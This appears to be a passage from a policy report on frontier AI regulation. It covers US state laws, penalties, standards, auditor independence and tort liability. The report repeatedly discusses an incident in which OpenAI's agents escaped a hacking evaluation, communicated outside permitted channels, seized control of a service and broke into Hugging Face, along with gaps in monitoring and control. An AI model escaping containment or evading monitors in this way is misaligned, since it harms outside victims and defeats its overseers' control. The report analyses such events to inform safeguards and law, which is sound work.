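They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions may prefer more rules. The weakest assumption seems to be that regulators can judge practices they could not have specified. An official who does not know which monitors exist may not notice that a developer has left one out. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on close oversight, because without it a principle leaves the decision to the company whose incentives are the problem.

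The three state laws adopt the principle but little of the oversight. Each lists subjects that a developer's safety policy must cover, including dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. None sets a required level of protection or lets an authority reject a policy for being too weak.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came first. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500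 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds. The New York act reached its final version in March 2026, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to The National Law Review.

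| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, if the regulator agrees to the schedule | Same, if the regulator agrees to the schedule |
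| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to review it every year. The developer may change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days of a material change. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The California and Illinois laws protect employees who report serious dangers, while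 the RAISE Act has no section on this.

These laws give companies' promises some legal force. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its safety policy faced mainly criticism. Now the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. But the company still decides what to promise, and it can make its promises vague so that they are harder to break.

Illinois goes furthest because it requires an audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the section on frameworks, so an auditor could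 find full compliance with a framework that was too weak.

California and New York both considered stricter laws than they passed. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, giving the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. New York's original bill also required outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they had judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act has no such prohibition.

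### What the penalties can deter

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours' worth, for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.002%, or about ten minutes' worth.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example promised the $20 million precaution in its framework and then left it out. The developer would save $20 million and risk a $1 million penalty, so it would still be $19 million better off if the attorney general were certain to sue and win. With a 50% chance of a penalty, the expected cost is $500,000. In New York or Illinois, the total penalty would exceed $20 million only after eight separate violations, the first at $1 million and the other seven at $3 million each.

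The penalties were higher in earlier drafts. California lawmakers reduced the state's maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York reduced its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Only the $30 million penalty would have exceeded the saving in this example.

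The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Even at a 2% chance of paying that, the expected cost would be $30 million, more than the precaution would cost. The Commission may impose far less than the maximum.

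This arithmetic underestimates compliance with duties that cost little to meet. A company saves little by not filing a report, so $1 million is probably enough to make it file, and many companies obey the law without comparing costs. The penalties are weakest where the safety choice is expensive, such as pausing a large training run. The National Law Review notes that the Illinois act creates legal exposure when a company's practices depart from its published commitments, which could lead it to promise less.

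Small frontier developers, like large ones, have to report critical safety incidents, but in all three states the main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

### Federal proposals to stop a dangerous model

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would add a stop order. The company confirmed in October 2026 that it was circulating the draft among members of Congress, after Politico reported on it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft turns a policy framework that Anthropic published in June into legislative text. That framework was meant only for developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

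Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would review the developers periodically. A developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it.

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the department could not stop a model itself and would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia. The judge could block release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of a disaster causing over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

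The numbers match California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the test is narrower. SB 53 covers risks that are foreseeable and material, even if they are not imminent, and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Imminence is a difficult standard for AI research. OpenAI did not recognise the danger in July while its own agents were acting, and a government lawyer outside the company would have had to prove it to a judge.

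Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the recent incidents caused harm on this scale. The court might still have been able to act, because the test concerns the risk a model poses rather than the damage it has already done. An escape that does little damage may still be evidence that the next one could do far more, but it is doubtful that a judge would accept it as proof of an imminent billion-dollar risk.

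The draft would also bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Depending on how courts read this provision alongside export law, it might prevent a repeat of the June suspension. Because the ban covers development but the court's power covers only release and use, it is unclear whether anyone in the federal government could stop a dangerous training run.

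Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as a company known for promoting safety that now had to defend itself. The objection is sound for any risk below the draft's thresholds. Above them, the draft would create an explicit power to stop a model for safety reasons, which the three state laws lack.

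Anthropic's proposed bill would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three states require. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* describes this as contradicting Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic could reply that its bill would be such a law, but that depends on whether the bill is strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

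In the summer of 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks. By mid-October, Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections, leaving the FRONTIER Act and another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, unpassed. On 5 November, Baker Botts wrote that several competing proposals were still under consideration.

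### Incidents that the reporting rules may miss

The three states share a definition of a critical safety incident, and the attack on Hugging Face may not meet it. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
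- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Nobody reported a death or injury from the attack, which rules out two of these categories. The second category probably does not apply either, because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The remaining category is deception. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service that was not meant for them and gained administrator control of it, but getting around a control does not necessarily deceive the people who set it up.

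The laws also exclude deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. ExploitGym tested whether agents could break into software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so this exclusion might not have applied. But a company that preferred not to report could reasonably argue that it did.

California narrowed its definition of a reportable incident. The legislative analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The change spares companies from reporting trivial events, but it also excludes near misses, which could warn an authority while there is still time to act.

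With a broader definition, the deadline would have determined whether an authority had to be told before the evaluations resumed. Suppose the definition had included agents communicating outside their permitted channels, which OpenAI's responders found on 27 June. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, a week before the evaluations resumed. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, five days after they resumed. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law.

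Even a prompt report might not have helped Hugging Face. The reports go to public bodies and are exempt from public-records laws. None of the three acts requires a developer to notify the victim of an attack by its model, although other laws or contracts may. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to other parts of government, and from 2027 it will publish yearly figures without naming companies.

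### Regulators with limited expertise

A report is useful only if someone at the regulator can understand it and has the power to respond. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise. The states have given the work to agencies whose main job is something else. California and Illinois use their emergency management agencies, and New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services.

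New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to cover the cost of running the law in proportional shares, so the regulator depends less on the state budget. A company cannot withhold payment after an unwelcome decision. Funding does not guarantee expertise, though, because the regulators need people whom the laboratories also want to hire.

New York's office can also write regulations to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it can learn from incidents and ask for more specific information, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. This power seems to be about transparency and probably does not let the office require a particular monitor or order a pause. California's law relies more on the legislature, because the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes.

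None of the three acts specifies what a regulator must do after reading a summary of risks from internal use. An official who found an alarming passage could pass it on or ask questions, but if the summary was complete and the developer had followed its own framework, the official would have no power under the acts to stop the work.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

A weak rule can also do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two kinds of company. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both. The companies then agree on how to share the revenue, the generalist invests in the model, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further.

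In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies invest in. The generalist brings it to level *b*₀ and the specialist raises it to *b*₁. Revenue is *r* times the final level, and the generalist receives a share *d* of it. Their profits are

generalist: *d* × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₀ × *b*₀²

specialist: (1 − *d*) × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₁ × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ show how expensive safety is for each company. Because of the squares, each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

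Suppose, as an invented example, that *r* is 4, both cost figures are 1, and the revenue split is fixed at half each. Without regulation, each company adds one unit of safety, so the final safety level is 2, and each company earns 3.

Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety level of 1.6 from the specialist alone. Safety drops from 2 to 1.6, because the generalist can add nothing and leave the specialist to reach the minimum by itself. The generalist's profit rises to 3.2 and the specialist's falls to 0.64. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety, while a minimum above 2 raises it.

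If the rule instead binds both companies, with a minimum of 1.2 for the generalist and 2.4 for the final product, safety rises to 2.4 and each company earns 3.36, more than it earned without regulation. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so both do too little without regulation. Under the rule, each can count on the other to do its part.

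Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern in a version that also includes performance, with one generalist and three specialists. Regulating only the specialists lowered safety in two of the three uses, while regulating only the generalist raised it slightly in all three. Regulating both kept that gain and also made the least safe product safer. They showed that weak rules can backfire in a wide range of conditions, as long as the generalist would invest something in safety without regulation and the specialist would make a profit.

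These results are theoretical, and some of the assumptions fit AI research poorly. Companies in the model always obey the rules because the penalties are strict, but a $1 million penalty may not make a company comply when compliance is expensive. Revenue in the model also depends on the safety of the product, so customers reward careful companies. Hugging Face, however, was not paying for the safety of OpenAI's experiment, and the model's profit calculations do not include harm to outsiders like it.

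The three state laws put duties on the company that trains the AI model, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires. The theoretical model is a better argument against laws that regulate only the uses of AI than against these three. Under a law that covers only uses, a laboratory could cut its own safety work and leave specialists to make up the difference. Specialists could not make up for an accident that happened in the laboratory before they received the AI model.

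## Technical standards and how they acquire legal force

The state laws on frontier models leave each developer to decide how much protection is enough. An agreed technical standard could settle part of this, for instance by specifying how to test a sandbox and what result counts as a pass. Engineers, companies and public bodies usually write such standards together, and the law can give them legal force in several ways.

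Lawyers also use "standard" to mean the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI certification, cites the state's version, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use "ordinary care or skill". After an accident, a judge or jury decides what ordinary care required in that case. Technical standards and legal rules both exist before the accident, but only legal rules are binding by themselves.

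### Management standards and measurable standards

A management standard describes how an organisation should run its safety work. Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit themselves and correct the faults they find. Outside bodies can certify that a company meets the standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Neither document sets a maximum level of risk or prescribes a particular safeguard for a dangerous test, so two companies could follow both and isolate their experiments very differently.

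A measurable standard specifies a test or safeguard precisely enough that two competent inspectors should reach the same answer. One example is the standard method for measuring airflow in a fume cupboard. An equivalent for AI agents might require the developer to plant a known weakness in a sandbox, let an agent escape through it, and time how long the monitors take to raise an alert. The standard could set a limit of 15 minutes.

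Developers can use management standards, general computer security standards and their own internal rules to contain experiments with AI agents, but there seems to be no agreed measurable standard. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published two months before the attack on Hugging Face, described the company's approach to risk as "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, and its security programme as aligned with ISO 27001, a management standard for information security. The company still did not run chain-of-thought monitors on ExploitGym. It may nevertheless have followed all of these documents, because they leave most of the choice of safeguards to the company's own assessment of its risks.

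Some of the rules OpenAI adopted after the attack are specific enough to become standards. For example, an inspector could check whether responders kept to the 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert. But other developers have not agreed to that limit.

### The presumption of conformity in the European Union

European product law gives standards legal force without making them compulsory. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but it has to show that the method meets the requirements.

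This work has run late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. A draft on quality management was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedures, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems and gave the delay as one reason.

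Those standards would do little for a laboratory training a general-purpose model, because a different part of the Act covers such models. The EU relies instead on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers that sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the Act, while those that do not sign must demonstrate this by other adequate means. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, so it offers less legal certainty than a harmonised standard. However, the Commission can take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

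The Code's safety chapter, which also covers development, works mostly like a management standard. A developer defines its own risk tiers, explains which risks it will accept and documents its reasons. OpenAI, for example, set three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A regulator can ask whether OpenAI applied its tiers but has no common scale for comparing them with another company's.

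### References to standards in American statutes

A statute can make a standard binding by requiring people to follow it. California's SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices into its safety framework, according to the official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The developer does not have to adopt any particular one of them.

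Illinois requires yearly audits, which must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but AI auditors have very few. The committee quotes a letter in which four industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standard procedures. The groups were opposing a bill on auditors, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but the committee also concluded that the lack of a framework was the main obstacle to mandatory audits. If no AI auditing standard exists when the Illinois audits begin, each auditor will have to decide what the law's wording means.

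### Industry custom and the *T.J. Hooper*

A standard can matter in court even if no statute mentions it. A developer can cite its compliance with a respected standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, and a victim can point out that a developer ignored one. This evidence is not conclusive, because courts do not let an industry decide for itself how careful it has to be.

The best-known authority for this is the *T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by a US federal appeals court. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters had missed weather forecasts that led other tugs to take shelter. Most coastal tug companies did not supply radios at the time, although a suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable.

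Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the courts must in the end decide what is required. He could have ruled more narrowly, since one company already equipped its tugs with radios and the industry had no uniform custom. Later courts have mostly cited the broader principle.

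Even if every laboratory had run its cyber evaluations without chain-of-thought monitors in July 2026, that would not have proved the practice reasonable. Like the radios, the monitors already existed, and OpenAI was using them on much of its other work. A court would still need evidence about what the monitors cost and whether they would have helped, and it might decide that a reasonable developer could not have foreseen such an unfamiliar danger in July.

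The same principle limits how much legal protection a written standard gives. If developers agreed on a weak test for sandboxes, passing it would help them in court but would not guarantee a win. A victim could still show that a better precaution was available at a reasonable price.

### Ball's proposal for private certifiers

A safe harbour can remove that uncertainty for the developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed one built on private certifiers. Government would license several competing certifiers, and each would publish its own technical standards for safety and security. Joining one would be optional. If a developer joined and passed yearly audits, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross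 negligence. Government could also revoke a certifier's licence, which would end the protection for all its clients.

The protection would not cover accidents in research. Ball accepted that OpenAI should probably face liability if one of its models got out of a test environment and started defrauding people online. He chose that example more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But he wanted regulation to cover the whole firm, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. A developer would therefore accept checks on its research in exchange for protection after release. That could be a good bargain for a company with millions of customers, but a laboratory that planned no release would have very little reason to join.

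Ball argued for removing lawsuits over misuse partly because he expected AI to become a platform for the rest of the economy, much like the phone network, and phone companies do not pay for the frauds that people commit by phone. Negligence also depends on which harms a company could reasonably foresee, which he thought nearly impossible to determine for a technology as general as intelligence. He added that only about half of the money awarded in American injury lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

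He also doubted that a single government regulator would do better. Professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, could lobby one agency to slow the technology down, whereas competing certifiers would be harder to capture. Congress might also fail to fund the agency. His example was the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips and has been short of money despite bipartisan support.

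The comparison with phone companies is the weakest part of this case. A phone company carries whatever its callers say, but an AI developer trains the model and influences which requests it refuses. Ball himself argued that developers are often better placed than the police to prevent misuse, for instance when a model could help commit 10,000 frauds in a day. Under his plan, developers' main reason to prevent those frauds would be the certifier's standards instead of the threat of damages, so the plan's success depends on how demanding the certifiers are. As already noted, the economic argument for safe harbours is also weaker for frontier developers.

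### Objections to certification with immunity

California lawmakers considered a broader version of this idea in SB 813. The organisation Fathom sponsored the bill. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper, although he presented the paper's views as his own. Under the version that the state Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April 2025, certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence would have protected developers, the businesses that deployed their models and the people who used them. It was not limited to misuse, so it might have covered harm from a certified model that escaped during a test.

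The committee's analysis warned that a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new risks or to do more than the certifier required. A business using the model would have a reason to avoid looking for risks, because evidence that it knew of a danger could help a victim prove intent. In the analysis's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Neither the company nor the developer would have had to compensate the family.

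Ball's exception for gross negligence would address some of this, since a company that ignored serious known faults would probably lose its protection. But a developer would still go unpunished for ordinary carelessness when a customer misused its model.

Competition between certifiers is harder to defend. Certifiers would be paid by the developers they certify, which gives them a reason to offer easier standards than their rivals. The threat of losing their licence discourages this, because developers would not want a certifier whose failure could cost them their protection. However, the more large developers a certifier had as clients, the more disruptive revoking its licence would be, so officials might hesitate to do it.

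The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that Fathom expected only a handful of organisations, including itself, to qualify as certifiers. With so few certifiers there would not be much of a market, though this does not make the proposal wrong.

### What SB 813 and AB 1405 enacted

In the spring of 2025, amendments weakened the bill's liability shield from a complete defence to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model took due care unless the victim's evidence showed otherwise. By January 2026 the bill centred on a new state commission for AI standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The legislature later dropped the commission too.

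The governor signed the final act on 9 September 2026, and it contains no liability shield. According to the text reproduced by GovBuddy, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to follow such a standard does not by itself create liability. This probably changes little. Courts could already consider industry standards, as a lawyers' group pointed out when it opposed the original bill, and under the *T.J. Hooper*, following industry practice already did not rule out negligence.

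SB 813 mainly sets up a way to recognise qualified AI auditors. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. The criteria concern an organisation's ability to assess an AI system or model "in operation". It isn't clear whether this includes a model still in training or testing, where the Hugging Face attack began.

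The companion act, AB 1405, covers auditors more generally. It requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the act without registering. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit, and may not audit a company if they have an interest that would be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final act does not include that restriction.

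In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws, Random Lengths News reported. Even so, neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

### How far standards can keep up with the research

A good standard needs something to measure, and measurements of some of the most serious risks are still poor. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and expects they may change substantially. It also treats a model's performance in a single round of testing as a lower bound on its abilities, since better tools or prompts may bring out more. A dangerous model could therefore pass a standard that relied on one round of testing.

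Containment is probably easier to standardise. Inspectors can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, whether monitors are running and how quickly someone responds to an alert, without knowing the model's goals or how capable it may become. But a capable agent may find a route that nobody thought to test, as OpenAI's agents did. A containment standard would need regular updates based on reports of real incidents, which developers do not always publish.

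Formal standards also take time to draft. The California Chamber of Commerce told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that established bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years to reach agreement. The Chamber was arguing against leaving the work to a small commission, but the long process it described also makes it hard to keep formal standards current in AI. Ball noted in 2025 that developers were already updating their models almost every week. Standards for safeguards may go out of date more slowly than standards for particular models, so committees could reasonably start with safeguards.

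The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Without them, a standards committee may write tests that do not work, but if they dominate it, they may write down what their employers already do and call it best practice. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Rivals may expose one another's weak points, but they all benefit from a standard that is cheap to meet. A court can disregard a standard that is too weak unless a safe harbour prevents it.

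### Who should choose the verifier

SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. That prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but the verifier still has an interest in being hired again. Suppose a verifier earns $3 million a year from one developer. It has a 90% chance of keeping the work next year if its report is mild and a 60% chance if the report is harsh. The harsh report would cost the verifier $900,000 in expected fees next year alone, even though this year's fee is the same either way.

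Even a verifier that charges nothing, as METR did after the July attack, depends on the company for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this pressure has made a particular report less critical, which is a reason to change the arrangement before harm is proven.

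In November 2026, a panel of four experts advising California's governor proposed that the state license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. It also suggested considering a system in which state officials assign evaluations, so that AI companies no longer hire their own auditors. In the invented example, the verifier's chance of further work would then depend on the state's opinion of its reports, and it would not lose work for writing a harsh but accurate one.

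Developers might still pay under this system, since the panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but that matters less if they cannot choose their auditor. Under Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, government would instead fund evaluators directly or arrange a common pool of money, so that no evaluator relied on a single developer. Pooled funding alone would not stop a developer from preferring a lenient evaluator, so it would work better combined with assignment.

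Having the state assign verifiers has its own weaknesses. Officials need enough expertise to match verifiers to the work and to recognise a poor report, and they could face political pressure to favour a lenient verifier or punish an unpopular company. If few organisations are qualified, the state might have little choice of whom to send. Some verifiers' staff will also hope to work for a frontier laboratory, whoever assigns the audits.

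An assigned verifier would also need a standard to check against. According to Random Lengths News, the panel recommended that the state set baseline safety and security standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted these recommendations, the standards would become binding, and verifiers could examine experiments long before release.

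## Liability when research causes harm

If an experiment injures someone, the victim can sue under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for wrongful harm to others. In the United States this is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case, and a developer can owe damages even if no AI statute covers its work. How tort law applies to AI research is still uncertain. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose models.

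The main doctrines are negligence, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity, and product liability. Four cases show where they differ:

- A released model: a user tells an agent to make money, and it hacks into strangers' bank accounts.
- An internal model that damages an outsider: a developer's engineers use an unreleased agent to maintain software, and it deletes a supplier's records.
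- An evaluation that reaches a real system: agents leave a test environment and break into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.
- Stolen weights: thieves copy an unreleased model from a poorly guarded server and use it to attack a hospital's computers.

The bank account example comes from van der Merwe and colleagues. They also imagined a computer worm that escapes from a capability test and damages machines around the world. They did so two years before OpenAI's agents got out of ExploitGym.

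### Negligence and the Hand formula

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care, fell short of reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A developer owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have no contract with it, have bought nothing from it, and have never used its models.

Judge Learned Hand, who decided the *T.J. Hooper*, expressed reasonable care as a formula fifteen years later. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke away from a pier in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

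*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident and *L* is the size of the loss. Strictly, *P* should be the fall in probability that the precaution brings, since some accidents would happen even with it.

In the running example, the precaution costs $20 million (*B*) and lowers the probability of a $10 billion loss by half a percentage point, so *P* × *L* is $50 million. A firm that skips the precaution is negligent because *B* is less than *P* × *L*. The formula does not include the firm's assets, so a firm with $3 billion is as negligent as one with $10 billion, although the smaller firm can pay only part of the damages.

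The same firm would win if it persuaded the court that the precaution lowered the risk by less than 0.2 percentage points, or one accident in 500 experiments. Nobody has run enough comparable experiments to settle a dispute over figures that small. Juries usually decide what a reasonable developer would have done without doing the calculation, and the formula is mainly a guide to the reasoning.

In research, the burden of a precaution also includes its effect on the experiment. OpenAI's cyber classifiers would have spoiled the ExploitGym results, while the monitors would only have used computing time. A court could therefore find that switching off the classifiers was reasonable but leaving out the monitors was careless. Switching off one protection also makes the remaining ones more valuable, because an escape is then more dangerous.

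A court would judge each decision by what the company knew or should have known at the time. OpenAI could argue that, when it first designed the test, it had little reason to expect agents to cooperate through a shared service. That argument is harder to make about its decision to resume the evaluations on 7 July, two days after it found that agents had taken control of that service.

If a developer broke a safety statute meant to protect people like the victim, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A rule set in advance can therefore make a later lawsuit easier to win.

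### Negligence in the four cases

Negligence could apply to all four cases, though a victim would have to prove different things in each. With a released model, the victim would usually have to show that the developer failed to test it properly or give it reasonable safeguards. If a criminal misused the model, the developer may argue that the criminal was the real cause of the harm. Courts tend to accept this argument when the misuse was unforeseeable, but developers publish warnings about such misuse, so they would have trouble claiming they did not foresee it. Even so, some courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and states may divide over AI in the same way.

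If an internal agent deletes a supplier's records, the supplier would look at what access the engineers gave the agent, who supervised it and whether anyone had first tested it on copies. If a model escapes during an evaluation, the evidence would concern how the developer isolated and monitored it and responded to earlier alerts. In either case, it makes no difference whether the developer meant to sell the model.

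If thieves steal a model's weights and use them to harm a hospital, the developer's carelessness may be partly to blame. To hold the developer liable, the hospital would have to show that the developer's security was unreasonably weak, that theft was foreseeable, and that the thieves could not have done the same damage with a model they could get elsewhere. The last point could be the hardest to prove, because freely available models may be almost as capable.

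The type of loss may also be an obstacle, because negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and many courts reject claims for purely financial loss. Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in, replace credentials and deal with the copying of private code. A court might treat much of that as purely financial loss, even if it agreed that OpenAI had been careless.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activity

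For a few activities, defendants are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. A well-known source of this rule is *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been negligent himself, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

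American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how great the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and whether it is unusual in the community. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, because few companies do it and the harm could be very large, but they noted that courts hesitate to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous.

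Of the four cases, this doctrine probably best fits testing an agent's hacking ability with its protections off. Few organisations do such testing, and it creates a danger that can escape, like water from a reservoir. The argument is weaker for an ordinary coding agent inside a company, since many businesses now use such agents. It is doubtful for stolen weights, which do harm only when someone else runs them. The developer of a released model has usually given up control of it, and courts typically refuse to apply this doctrine to dangerous objects after their maker has sold them.

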